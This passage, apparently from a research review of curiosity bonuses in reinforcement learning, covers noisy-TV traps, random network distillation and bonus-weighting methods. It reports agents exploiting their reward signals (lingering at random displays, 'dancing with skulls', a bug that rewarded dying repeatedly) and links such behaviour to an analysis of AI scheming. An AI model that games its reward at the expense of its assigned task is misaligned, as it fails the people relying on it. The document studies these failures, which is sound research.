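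The method relies on the model to distinguish noise from its own ignorance. For a given squared error, the loss above is lowest at σ² = error²/λ, whatever caused the error. If the model learns to predict high variance in a new room before it learns to predict what the room looks like, the subtraction also removes the bonus for exploring that room. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction isn't guaranteed to remove only noise, and that variance estimates can be unreliable in situations unlike the training data, where an exploring agent spends much of its time.

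The method did well in the paper's own tests, which used small grid worlds with four or six rooms. In these worlds, an otherwise useless action replaced about half of the next observation with random values. An agent with an ordinary squared-error bonus visited far fewer places when this action was available, while the agent with the corrected bonus was almost unaffected. In *Bank Heist*, the correction made the car visit more of the maze, but the agent scored poorly because it no longer profited from the trap.

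Hou and colleagues later found the method less robust. They trained it on pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. The corrected bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair, but only after about 400 training steps. Before that, the bonus differed between the two kinds, and for a time an agent would have preferred the random pairs.

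### Predicting in hindsight

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the variance. They illustrate their idea with a player who bets that a hidden die shows six and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but it follows from the rules once the player learns what the die showed. Someone who understands the game can therefore explain every outcome in hindsight, even though they can't predict it.

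The method works in three steps:

1. After each transition, a network called the generator looks at what happened and produces a hindsight vector z, a list of numbers meant to capture the part that was down to chance.
2. A second network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the earlier observation, the action and z. Its error provides the bonus.
3. A third network, the critic, checks whether z reveals anything about the earlier observation and action. Training penalises the generator if it does.

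For the TV, z can be the channel number, which makes the reconstruction perfect and the bonus zero. Without the critic, the generator could copy the whole outcome into z. Reconstruction would then be perfect everywhere, even in rooms the agent had never seen, and the agent would have no reason to explore.

Jarrett and colleagues added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, a strong prediction-error method from 2022, and compared the two. In a small maze, one action covered the agent's view with random pixels. The original agent chose that action endlessly, while the hindsight agent explored as well as it did without noise. They also tested *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the chosen one. This can turn an ordinary doorway into a noisy TV, with the agent stepping back and forth between two rooms. Trained on the bonus alone,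 the original agent made almost no progress. The hindsight agent found most of the rooms, though about 25 per cent fewer than without sticky actions. Its average score fell by about 75 per cent, probably because the game is harder to survive when the controls are unreliable.

In *Bank Heist*, the hindsight agents scored far higher than the original ones, although a high score in this game is weak evidence of exploration, given what Mavor-Parker and colleagues found. After 1.2 million training steps, an agent trained on both the bonus and the game score was earning almost 20,000 points, while one trained on the bonus alone was earning 2,000. By the end of training, at 3 million steps, the bonus-only agent was ahead. Jarrett and colleagues think the first agent stayed in each city to collect small rewards, while the second moved on to new cities, where it found more. The game score played no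 part in the second agent's training, but to an observer, that agent would have seemed to give up small rewards now for larger ones later.

The hindsight method can still fail if z is too short to hold all the randomness in the environment, because some noise then stays in the bonus and can trap the agent. If z is very long, it becomes harder to keep predictable information out of it. The right length depends on how random the environment is, which designers rarely know, and Jarrett and colleagues used 256 numbers throughout. They found that some predictable information leaked into z, though the critic removed much of it. Most of their comparisons used three training runs, and a broader test on ten hard Atari games used only one run per game.

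### Rewarding improvement instead of error

The oldest remedy dates from 1991, the same year as the problem. Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the first researchers to build curious agents, proposed a bonus equal to the drop in prediction error over time, now known as learning progress. If the forward model's prediction error at the door falls from 3 bits to 1 and then to 0, the agent earns a bonus of 2 and then 1. The error at the TV stays at 3 bits, so the agent earns nothing there.

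Learning progress is hard to measure because it is a small difference between two noisy errors. Learning Progress Monitoring, a 2025 method by Hou and colleagues, addresses this by training a second model, the error model, to predict how large the forward model's error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the predicted old error minus the actual new one, both on a logarithmic scale. Using a prediction averages out the noise in any single old error. Hou and colleagues prove that without this averaging, the bonus can be negative even when the forward model has learned something. They also prove that their bonus is zero exactly when the forward model has learned nothing, but this proof assumes bell-shaped noise of constant size, which real environments may not have.

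On the digit pairs, the bonus reached zero for both kinds after about 150 steps, compared with 400 for variance subtraction. In a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using this bonus reached 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. These were the best results in both noisy versions. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from places already visited in the episode did slightly better.

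The same paper compares the methods directly in *Mountain Car*, where a car has to build up speed in a valley to climb out. The experimenters divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and returned random readings. One rival method trains several forward models and rewards the agent where their predictions disagree, because models trained on enough of a TV's output should all predict the same average picture.

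| Bonus | Cells visited without noise (%) | With noise (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4 |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1 |
| Error minus estimated variance | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0 |
| Error on inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9 |

Inverse-dynamics features were excellent until the agent could produce the noise itself, and then they were the worst of the seven methods tested. Learning progress held up best with noise, but its 6-point lead over disagreement is well within the spread of its own five runs, about 15 points. Without noise, it explored clearly less than disagreement. Hou and colleagues did not test hindsight representations, so the two most promising remedies have not been compared directly.

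In Atari games, a learning-progress bonus gave the best score in four of six settings. When random photographs appeared whenever the agent idled, its score in *Space Invaders* fell by 3.9 per cent, whereas the method that had scored highest without this noise lost its entire score. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus declined as the agent ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered an unseen area after about 20 million steps. A faded learning-progress bonus can therefore return and renew the agent's incentive to give up task reward.

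Learning-progress bonuses can also lead an agent to abandon patterns it could learn, the reverse of the noisy TV problem. If a pattern is regular but too difficult for the forward model at its current stage, the prediction error doesn't fall, and the agent gets as little bonus as it would from static. It may leave before the model has enough data to start learning the pattern.

A more principled bonus rewards the agent for information gain, the reduction in its uncertainty about how the environment works. The agent assigns a probability to each way the environment might work and updates these probabilities after every observation. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that such bonuses fall to zero as the agent becomes certain. The exact calculation is infeasible in realistic environments, so designers approximate it, for example with groups of neural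 networks.

### A best policy that avoids the answer

Viteri and colleagues show that a capable agent can fall into these traps even when it knows that the TV is random and plans far enough ahead to value real knowledge. They use the alarm environment in which a count bonus led the agent to skip the only useful inspection. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but it permanently switches off the random display.

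Inspection is the better experiment in a strong sense. The rule behind the display is known, so an agent that inspects can generate equally good random digits and colours itself. If it plays instead, it has no way to generate the answer that inspection would have given, and the alarm's silence can't settle the question, because the alarm might still ring later.

Viteri and colleagues consider two rewards for predictive surprise, −log₂ q and −q, where q is the probability that the agent's forecast assigned to what it then observed. They prove that for both rewards, at every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the best policies are exactly those that skip the inspection.

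For the logarithmic reward, adding up the bits shows why. The agent initially believes there is an even chance that the alarm will never ring. If it does ring, each successive delay is half as likely as the one before. After the first step, observations of the display and the alarm alternate.

| Observation | Average surprise after inspecting (bits) | Average surprise when playing (bits) |
|---|---|---|
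| First step | 2 | 2 |
| Each later look at the display | 0 | 1 |
| First chance for the alarm to ring | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| All chances for the alarm to ring, added up | 1 | 2 |

Playing and inspecting earn the same bonus at the first step, because the inspection's answer comes with a random colour and is as hard to predict as the display. After that, playing never earns less. The display provides 1 bit at every other step, and the alarm is also more surprising to an agent that didn't find out whether to expect it. The discounted advantage from the display alone is γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + …, or γ/(1 − γ²), which is 0.1 bits at γ = 0.1 and 4.7 bits at γ = 0.9. This advantage is positive for any γ above 0 and grows with γ, so a more patient agent gains more by not inspecting.

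Empowerment, a reward for being able to influence future observations, does not lead the agent to inspect in the same environment. The agent keeps the display on because it can choose which digit an active display shows. Information gain does lead the agent to inspect at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

Some measures of learning resemble information gain but are less reliable. Viteri and colleagues give a second example with 16 equally likely worlds, which differ in four unknown bits. The agent can learn all four bits at once, or only three of them, one at a time. Suppose its reward is the total absolute change in the probabilities it assigns to the worlds. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, since the probabilities of 15 worlds fall from 1/16 to 0 and that of the remaining world rises from 1/16 to 1. Learning a single bit earns 1, so the agent can earn more by learning only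 three bits one at a time, for a total reward of 3.

In the alarm proof, the agent skips the inspection even though its forecasts are exactly right given what it has seen, it has unlimited time to plan, and raising γ to any value below 1 doesn't change its choice. The fault therefore lies in the reward itself. A tester who saw such an agent pass up useful information couldn't attribute this to short-sightedness or a poor forward model.

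The proof doesn't establish what a trained agent would do, because training may never find the best policy for the reward it uses. A learning algorithm also tries many actions during training, including the inspection, so it may collect the answer then even if its final policy would not. And a neural forward model would have to learn the display's rule first, so for a time it would learn something from the display.

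The alarm environment also has no task reward. If knowing the answer helped the agent earn more on a task, it might inspect. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the display alone is worth about 2.4 units of reward, so inspecting would have to bring in more than that. Designers can try to keep the bonus from competing with the task reward by converting the bonus into a form that leaves the best policy for the task unchanged. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the size of the rewards and on how training goes, as it did for the agents that eventually left the TV and reached the goal of the maze.

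## Random network distillation

A noisy TV traps a curious agent because chance decides part of what the forward model has to predict. Random network distillation (RND) avoids this by having one neural network take the observation the agent has just reached and try to reproduce the output of a second network, rather than predict what will happen next. The second network's parameters are random and never change. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method. It also describes what the agent did once it had collected the game rewards it knew how to get, which gives some idea of how far a bonus can lead an agent away from its task.

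### The algorithm

The network with fixed parameters is the target, f. It turns an observation, such as a game screen, into a list of numbers that have no meaning of their own. The predictor, f̂, receives the same observation and tries to output the same list. When the agent reaches an observation x′, it earns a bonus equal to the squared distance between the two lists:

r_int = ‖f̂(x′) − f(x′)‖²

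The training program then adjusts the predictor to reduce this distance on the screens the agent has collected. Neural networks make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so the novelty bonus for familiar screens soon becomes small.

Burda and colleagues checked this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits. Most of the images were zeros, which stood for familiar situations, and a varying number showed another digit. The more examples of the other digit a predictor had trained on, the smaller its error on new images of that digit. The test also answered the objection that a predictor could in principle learn to copy the target perfectly, which would remove the bonus even in places the agent had never visited. Ordinary training didn't generalise that far.

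The blog post *How to Break Your Random Network Distillation* applied RND to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed local rules. When the predictor and target networks both processed the grid in small patches, the predictor learned a rule that worked everywhere, so new scenes earned no larger a bonus than old ones. The post also describes a bug that gave the target new random parameters in every episode. The predictor had to start learning again each time, so the bonus kept returning, which would give an agent a new reason to leave its task in every episode.

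The raw error varies between games and during training, which makes it hard to choose a single bonus weight. Burda and colleagues divide the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic return. They also rescale the observations, because a frozen target can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, and its output might otherwise hardly change from one screen to the next. The bonus still fades with experience, but the divisor tends to shrink as typical errors do, which slows the fading.

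The agent learns with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that needs an estimate of the return from each situation. The part of the network that supplies this estimate is a value head. RND has one value head for the game reward and another for the bonus, and adds their outputs:

V = V_E + V_I

A return is a sum of rewards, so it can be split in this way exactly, and each part can have its own discount factor. Burda and colleagues used γ_E = 0.999 for the game reward and γ_I = 0.99 for the bonus in their main comparisons. The agent chooses an action 15 times a second, so a game reward 20 seconds away keeps 74 per cent of its value, while a bonus 20 seconds away keeps 5 per cent. They also clipped each game reward to between −1 and 1 and gave it twice the weight of the bonus, which is equivalent to β = 0.5.

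*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) interprets V_I as a prediction of how much novelty the agent will accumulate from its current position. An RND agent can therefore cross familiar ground that earns it nothing, as long as it can reach enough novelty soon afterwards. Agents trained on the bonus alone explored more rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* with γ_I at 0.999 than at 0.99. When the game reward was included, raising γ_E to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising γ_I to 0.999 made it worse.

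### Four sources of prediction error

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong:

1. **Too little data.** The predictor has seen few similar examples.
2. **Chance.** The thing to be predicted is random.
3. **An unsuitable model.** The predictor lacks necessary information, or is too simple to fit the answer.
4. **Imperfect learning.** A good predictor exists, but training fails to find it.

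Prediction error indicates novelty only when it comes from a lack of data. RND removes error caused by chance, because the target always gives the same output for the same screen. It also removes error caused by an unsuitable model, since designers can give the predictor the same architecture and input as the target.

Imperfect learning remains a problem, and the bonus itself is another. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) found that the bonus is inconsistent between states at the start and end of training. Two rooms that are equally new to the agent can earn it different bonuses, so it may give up more task reward for one than for the other simply because of the networks' random starting parameters.

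OpenAI announced RND as immune to the noisy-TV problem. This is true for a TV with eight channels, because the predictor learns all eight pictures and the bonus fades, even though the order of the channels stays random. White noise is harder, because the same picture never appears twice and the predictor may never have enough data. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use RND in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* but warn that it can keep treating random observations as highly novel.

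### Results in 2018

Burda and colleagues compared three agents on six Atari games with rare rewards. One had the RND bonus and one had no bonus. The third had an ordinary prediction-error bonus, based on forward dynamics, that used the target network's output as its features. The two agents with bonuses were otherwise trained the same way. Most experiments ran for about 2 billion frames, with 128 copies of the game in parallel.

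| Game | RND | No bonus | Forward-dynamics bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The *Montezuma's Revenge* score was among the first to beat the human average without expert demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. In a larger run with 1,024 parallel copies of the game, the mean rose to 10,070. A smaller run that trained for a long time visited all 24 rooms of the first level and completed it once, for a score of 17,500. The benefit of RND varied widely, even among games chosen for their rare rewards. It made little difference in *Solaris*, and none of the agents found a positive reward in *Pitfall!*.

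The agent with the forward-dynamics bonus scored only 400 in *Montezuma's Revenge* because it ended up going back and forth between two rooms. Sticky actions, which took effect a quarter of the time, made the doorway a noisy TV because the forward model couldn't predict whether the next step would take the character across. RND's bonus doesn't depend on predicting which room comes next, so it is small once both screens are familiar.

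The agent with no bonus scored about 2,100 points more than the one stuck in the doorway, which is a rough measure of how much the bonus lowered the score. Probably not all of this difference is reward-forgoing exploration in the strict sense, because the trapped agent may never have learned to collect those points.

### Later scores on *Montezuma's Revenge*

Agents with more elaborate bonuses improved on RND only slowly. *Agent57* (2020) reports a mean score of 9,352 for an agent that uses RND as one component of its bonus. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57's successor, MEME, reached 12,437 after 1 billion frames, compared with 8,666 for Agent57 after 90 billion.

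Much higher scores came from programs that can return the game to a saved position. *Go-Explore* (2019) averaged 43,763, or 666,474 with hand-coded knowledge of the game, and *First return, then explore* (2020) reports that the method can substantially exceed the human record of 1.2 million. Mhammedi and Cohan reached 196,312 without game-specific knowledge. Their search runs many copies of the game and periodically restarts them from the surviving copy with the highest score. It uses RND's error only to break ties, so it never gives up reward for novelty when choosing where to restart. Without the RND error, however, the search failed to finish the first level. After the search, a separate stage of training turned the best trajectories into a policy.

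The game is still hard for agents that can't reset it and have less time to learn. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) trained an agent called Wayfarer on one copy of the game for 200 million frames. Its average score was 4,187, below the human average but well above the 1,829 of DreamerV3, a leading agent that learns partly from imagined experience.

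Researchers also use RND with language models. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) computes an RND bonus from a model's internal features while training it on mathematics problems, and finds this form of novelty bonus especially effective.

### Dancing with skulls

Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected all the game rewards it could reliably get, it often settled into interacting with dangerous objects. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers called this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

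"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" suggests that the agent may keep returning to dangerous situations because they are hard to reach and survive, and so make up little of its past experience. The predictor has had less practice on them than on safer screens, so they still earn a bonus. The evidence is informal, because it comes from watching the agent play without measuring how often it returned to dangerous situations or how much score it lost by doing so.

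By its own estimate, the agent has almost no game reward left to lose when it risks its life dancing, which the game doesn't reward. Burda and colleagues used the extrinsic value head, V_E, to judge which rewards the agent could reliably get, and the dancing began once that estimate had fallen. The agent could earn more points per hour by ending the game and collecting the same rewards again in a new one, but its objective doesn't count those points because the extrinsic return stops at game over. An observer counting points over many games would therefore see the agent forgoing reward to explore, even though its own value estimates show hardly any loss.

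Lost lives are a poor measure of sacrifice for a similar reason. One version of Go-Explore learned to give up lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. *First return, then explore* attributes this to the lack of a penalty for losing a life. The agent often had no lives left when it reached the level's last room, where a bug in the emulated game stopped it from going further.

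Agents trained on the RND bonus alone are a clearer case of giving up reward. They needed keys to open doors and reach new rooms, so their scores rose at first, and four out of five runs in one setting reached a best score of 6,700. Scores later fell because picking up a key earned almost no bonus once it had become routine, and without the game reward the agents had no other reason to keep doing it.

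### Novelty after game over

In RND, the extrinsic return stops at the end of a game, but the intrinsic return continues into the next one. Burda and colleagues explain this choice with a player called Alice, who is attempting a difficult manoeuvre to reach what may be a secret room. If her future reward dropped to zero at game over, she would be too cautious to try. Her real loss from failing is the time it takes to play through the familiar opening again.

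Suppose an agent can attempt a jump that succeeds 3 times in 10. Success leads to a room with novelty worth 10 units, and failure ends the game. If the agent stays, it can expect novelty worth 4 units. When the intrinsic return stops at game over, jumping is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the agent stays. When the return continues into a new game, whose start is worth 3, jumping is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, so the agent jumps.

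Let W be the weighted game reward that the agent still expects in the current game and loses only if the jump fails. The jump fails with probability 0.7, so jumping loses the agent 0.7W on average. It also adds 1.1 units of intrinsic return, so it is worthwhile only if W is below about 1.6. A single nearby reward, clipped to 1 and then doubled, would be enough to make the agent collect it before jumping. This may partly explain why the dancing starts only when the reliable rewards are gone.

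In experiments, agents trained on the bonus alone scored higher and found more rooms when their intrinsic return continued past game over than when it stopped there. With the game reward included, agents whose intrinsic return continued still found more rooms but scored about the same.

The extrinsic return should not continue past game over in the same way, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose, and repeat this forever. OpenAI describes a bug that did make it continue, which the team found only because the extrinsic value estimates rose and fell in a suspiciously regular pattern.

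Carlsmith's analysis treats concern for what happens after the training episode as a prerequisite for scheming. An RND agent can appear to meet this condition if a single game is taken as the episode, because it may accept a game over, and lose the remaining game reward, for novelty in the next game. It needs no goal of its own to do this, since the training signal rewards the behaviour directly. It also doesn't have to look far ahead. At γ_I = 0.99, something new that appears 20 seconds into the next game counts for only 5 per cent of its value, the same as if the game had not ended.

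### Keys and doors

To complete the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent must save keys for later. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The final room is behind two doors, so the agent must reach them with two keys. Other doors along the way are easier to find, and opening one brings an immediate reward. Lintunen and Machado add that the agent must collect at least three keys, save two of them until the third-to-last room, and visit at least 15 rooms.

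The RND agent rarely saves its keys. Burda and colleagues conclude that it does so only by chance, because the bonus for saving keys is too small to make up for the game reward the agent would lose. They regard RND as good enough for local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not for decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long time.

The discount factors help explain why. Suppose an agent with one key is standing next to a door. If it opens the door now, it gets a weighted reward of 2. If it saves the key for a later door, it gets the same 2 there, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step, plus the novelty bonus behind that door, discounted by γ_I per step. The table gives the novelty bonus that would make waiting worthwhile.

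| Steps to the later door | Game reward lost by waiting | Novelty needed at γ_I = 0.99 | Novelty needed at γ_I = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (7 seconds) | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 300 (20 seconds) | 0.52 | 10.6 | 0.7 |
| 500 (33 seconds) | 0.79 | 120 | 1.3 |

Since the program divides the bonus by the standard deviation of the intrinsic return, one unit of bonus is roughly the normal variation in that return. An agent can easily find half a unit but has no realistic chance of finding 120. The calculation also makes waiting look better than it is, because it ignores any novelty behind the nearer door and assumes that the agent knows the later door exists.

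The RND bonus may do little to draw an agent to keys. *RIDE* (2020) measured the bonus in a maze with locked doors and keys hidden in boxes. The bonus was nearly the same for every action, and often lower for handling objects than for moving around. In the version of Go-Explore with hand-coded knowledge, the designers built in a preference for keys. According to *TopoExplore* (2026), the rule for choosing which saved position to explore from gave a weight of 10 to having more keys, compared with 0.3 and 0.1 for the terms for horizontal and vertical position.

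An RND agent can accept a game over for the sake of novelty but fail to save a key for half a minute. Both behaviours are consistent with how it discounts the novelty bonus. Its intrinsic return continues past the end of an episode, but loses about 1 per cent of its value with every step. The agent's sacrifices for novelty are therefore mostly local. In any game, it takes risks when it has little game reward left to lose and something unfamiliar is close by. A tester who checked only whether the agent cared about events after the episode could greatly overestimate how far ahead it looks. The same bonus could support longer sacrifices with a higher γ_I, so the limit comes from this design and doesn't apply to every novelty bonus.

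Wasting keys also doesn't show that the agent is short-sighted about game reward. At γ_E = 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value, and completing the level opens a new one with more rewards. The extrinsic value head could in principle learn that saving keys leads to more reward, but it learns from the agent's experience, and the agent has almost never finished the level.

Agents can learn to wait for reward when search supplies that experience. Mhammedi and Cohan trained their final policies on game reward alone, starting from successful trajectories found by their search. Some of the highest-scoring policies go back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the first room's key reappears, which can be quicker than fetching keys from distant rooms. On screen, this would look much like the agent stuck in the doorway in 2018, which shuttled between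 two rooms to collect a bonus for its own prediction errors.

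## How much task reward bonuses cost, and bonuses that cannot change the best policy

To measure how much task reward an agent loses because of a bonus, researchers train the same agent with and without it and compare the task scores. They need this comparison because watching an agent dance with skulls doesn't show how many points it gives up. In games with frequent rewards, they have often found that a bonus makes no difference or lowers the score. A smaller β reduces the loss, but bonuses can also be designed to guide exploration without changing which policy is best.

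### One agent, several bonuses

By 2019, results on exploration were hard to compare because each team combined its bonus with a different learning algorithm and a different amount of training. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) removed both differences by adding each bonus to the same agent, a strong descendant of Q-learning called Rainbow, and training it for 200 million frames per game. They tested pseudo-counts, prediction error on inverse-dynamics features, and RND. For comparison, they trained Rainbow with ε-greedy exploration, which adds no bonus and takes a random action some of the time (1 per cent after an initial period).

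The team tuned every bonus on *Montezuma's Revenge*, as was common. In that game, ε-greedy did badly, while agents with bonuses consistently reached 2,500 points. Pseudo-counts, the oldest of the three bonuses, reached 5,000 and matched the newer ones. But in most other games with rare rewards, ε-greedy did about as well as the bonuses, and in *Gravitar* it did clearly better.

They also tested five games that researchers traditionally use for tuning, four of which need little exploration. Pseudo-counts lowered the score in every game except *Seaquest*. RND and inverse-dynamics error matched ε-greedy but never beat it. Tuning is one likely reason for the losses, since a β that suits *Montezuma's Revenge*, where there is little reward to lose, can be far too large for other games.

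Taïga and colleagues conclude that bonuses generally hurt performance in easy games, but their results clearly support this only for pseudo-counts. They also ran RND without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had combined with it. The lost points may include some that the agent never learned to collect, as with Burda and colleagues' agent that got stuck in a doorway.

### Moving dots and 61 games

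*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) uses a small map to show how a bonus can distract an agent. One spot at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. A corridor along the bottom contains dots, which move to random places at the start of each episode. The new arrangements keep the RND bonus from fading, so the corridor works much like a noisy TV. Agents trained with RND collected less task reward than agents trained without a bonus. Some of them may never have found the spot at the top, so they probably missed part of this reward rather than giving it up.

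The same team then compared RND with training on task reward alone in 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They calculated the probability of improvement, which is the chance that a run with RND outscores a run without it, averaged over the games. It was 0.49, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.52, so adding the bonus was about as likely to lower the score as to raise it.

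This average combines very different results, with RND far ahead in *Montezuma's Revenge* and far behind in *James Bond*. The measure also ignores the size of each win, so a value near 0.5 doesn't mean the gains and losses in points cancel out.

Tuning β for each game helped less than one might expect. In a sample of games, no setting consistently improved on the default. A bonus about as large as the task reward greatly helped in *James Bond* but hurt in *Yars' Revenge*. *James Bond* counts as easy to explore, yet a bonus larger than the task reward worked better there than a very small one. The rarity of a game's rewards is therefore a poor guide to the right β.

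### Adjusting the weight during training

Chen and colleagues proposed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method that automatically adjusts the balance between task reward and the bonus. It starts from the constraint that the agent should maximise the mixed reward only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. If this constraint were applied literally, the bonus would only break ties between policies that are equally good at the task. Nobody knows the best possible task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses it as the benchmark.

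A multiplier α, which is never negative, turns the constraint into part of the reward. The mixed policy maximises the discounted sum of

(1 + α)·r_ext + β·r_int

This ranks policies the same way as an ordinary mixed reward with bonus weight β/(1 + α). With β = 5, raising α from 0 to 4 cuts the effective weight from 5 to 1. In the earlier example with two actions and a count bonus, that would reduce the loss from 24 units to zero.

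Training repeats three steps:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the program uses its experience to train the task-only policy. This continues until the training objective stops improving.
2. The task-only policy plays, and the program uses its experience to train the mixed policy, again until progress stops.
3. The program estimates which policy earns more task reward. If the mixed policy earns less, the program raises α, which weakens the bonus. If the mixed policy earns more, the program lowers α.

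Learning from another policy's experience works only when the two behave similarly, so the training objective discourages large differences between them.

On the map with the moving dots, α fell for roughly the first 500,000 steps, levelled off as the agent found the rewarding spot, and rose after about a million. EIPO collected more task reward there than RND or training without a bonus. Across the 61 Atari games, its probability of beating training on task reward alone was 0.65 (0.62 to 0.67), and its probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule was 0.59. In most games α rose over time, but in *Carnival* it fell late in training as the score jumped, and a fixed schedule would not have made that change.

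An agent trained with EIPO can still give up task reward. EIPO compares the mixed policy only with the task-only policy it has trained so far, so if that policy is poor, the mixed policy can satisfy the constraint and still earn much less task reward than is possible. The gains were also less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with an inverse-dynamics bonus. They suggest that the initial α and the size of its updates may need to suit the bonus.

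### The weight in a vision-language agent

Agents built on language models are also sensitive to β. In *What You Think Is What You See*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that processes images and text, on tasks such as box-pushing puzzles, indoor navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. Before acting, the model writes a prediction of what will happen. Its bonus grows with the distance between an internal representation of this prediction and a representation of the next image.

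Performance peaked when the bonus's weight, β, was between 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.5 the bonus distracted the agent from its task, and when β was too low the agent explored too little. With suitable weights, the bonus raised the average score across all tasks from 0.81 to 0.86 when the task reward included detailed feedback on the model's reasoning, and from 0.76 to 0.80 when it didn't.

Li and colleagues found that the bonus tended to fade too early, so their program resets the small network that links predictions to images whenever that network's error stops changing. This makes familiar scenes surprising again. Success rates rose after these resets, but each reset gives the agent a new incentive to leave its task.

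### What the task reward already teaches

How much task reward an agent loses to a bonus also depends on what it can learn from the task reward alone. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) varied the task reward in a single maze. The agent must follow an invisible path to a visible goal, and each wrong step sends it back to the start, so to succeed it has to remember which steps were safe.

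The experiments used two bonuses, E3B and NovelD. E3B rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode, so the same observation can count as new again in the next episode. NovelD rewards moves from more familiar places to less familiar ones, but only on the first visit in an episode, and it was much smaller than E3B in these experiments. The table gives the average percentage of successful episodes for five types of neural network with memory.

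| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reaching the goal | 16 | 38 | 36 |
| For each step of progress along the path | 49 | 39 | 51 |
| For the goal, plus a little for returning to known squares | 4 | 37 | 35 |

E3B more than doubled the success rate when the agent had only the goal to learn from, but lowered it by 10 points when the task reward already led the agent along the path. Frequent reward didn't always remove the need for a bonus, since agents rewarded often for returning to known squares nearly always failed without one.

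### Bonuses that cancel out

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of bonus that can't change the best policy, whatever its size. The method is called potential-based shaping. The designer assigns each state s a number φ(s), its potential, which is higher for states that seem more promising. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

F = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

A move to a much more promising state earns a bonus, and a move back incurs a charge. Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted sum is

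[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = −φ(s₀)

The γφ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γφ(s₁) from the second, and the later terms cancel in the same way. After k steps, only −φ(s₀) and γᵏφ(s_k) remain, and the second shrinks to zero as k grows if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total therefore depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

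Suppose an agent starts in a room with potential 0, next to a TV with potential 5, and γ is 0.9. Walking to the TV gives a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each further step in front of it gives 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which adds up to −4.5 after discounting if the agent stays forever. If the agent goes straight back instead, it gets −5 one step later, which is also −4.5 after discounting. The bonuses total zero either way. An ordinary bonus of 4.5 per look would have a discounted total of 45 for an agent that never left.

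In tasks that end, the program must also set the potential of the final state to zero. Otherwise the agent could gain extra reward by finishing in a state with high potential.

Ordinary novelty bonuses aren't potential-based. They reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar places but don't subtract that reward when it leaves, so a trip out and back yields a net bonus. They also depend on what the agent has seen before, not just on where it is. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that, among bonuses that depend on the agent's latest move, only potential-based ones preserve the best policy in every possible task.

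### Potentials that depend on the agent's history

A room is new only in relation to what the agent has already seen, so novelty can't be a potential of the current state alone. Lidayan and colleagues therefore let φ depend on the agent's whole history h, meaning everything it has observed since training began:

F = γ·φ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

For example, φ could be the number of different places the agent has visited. Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about such bonuses, one for learning algorithms and one for the policies they produce.

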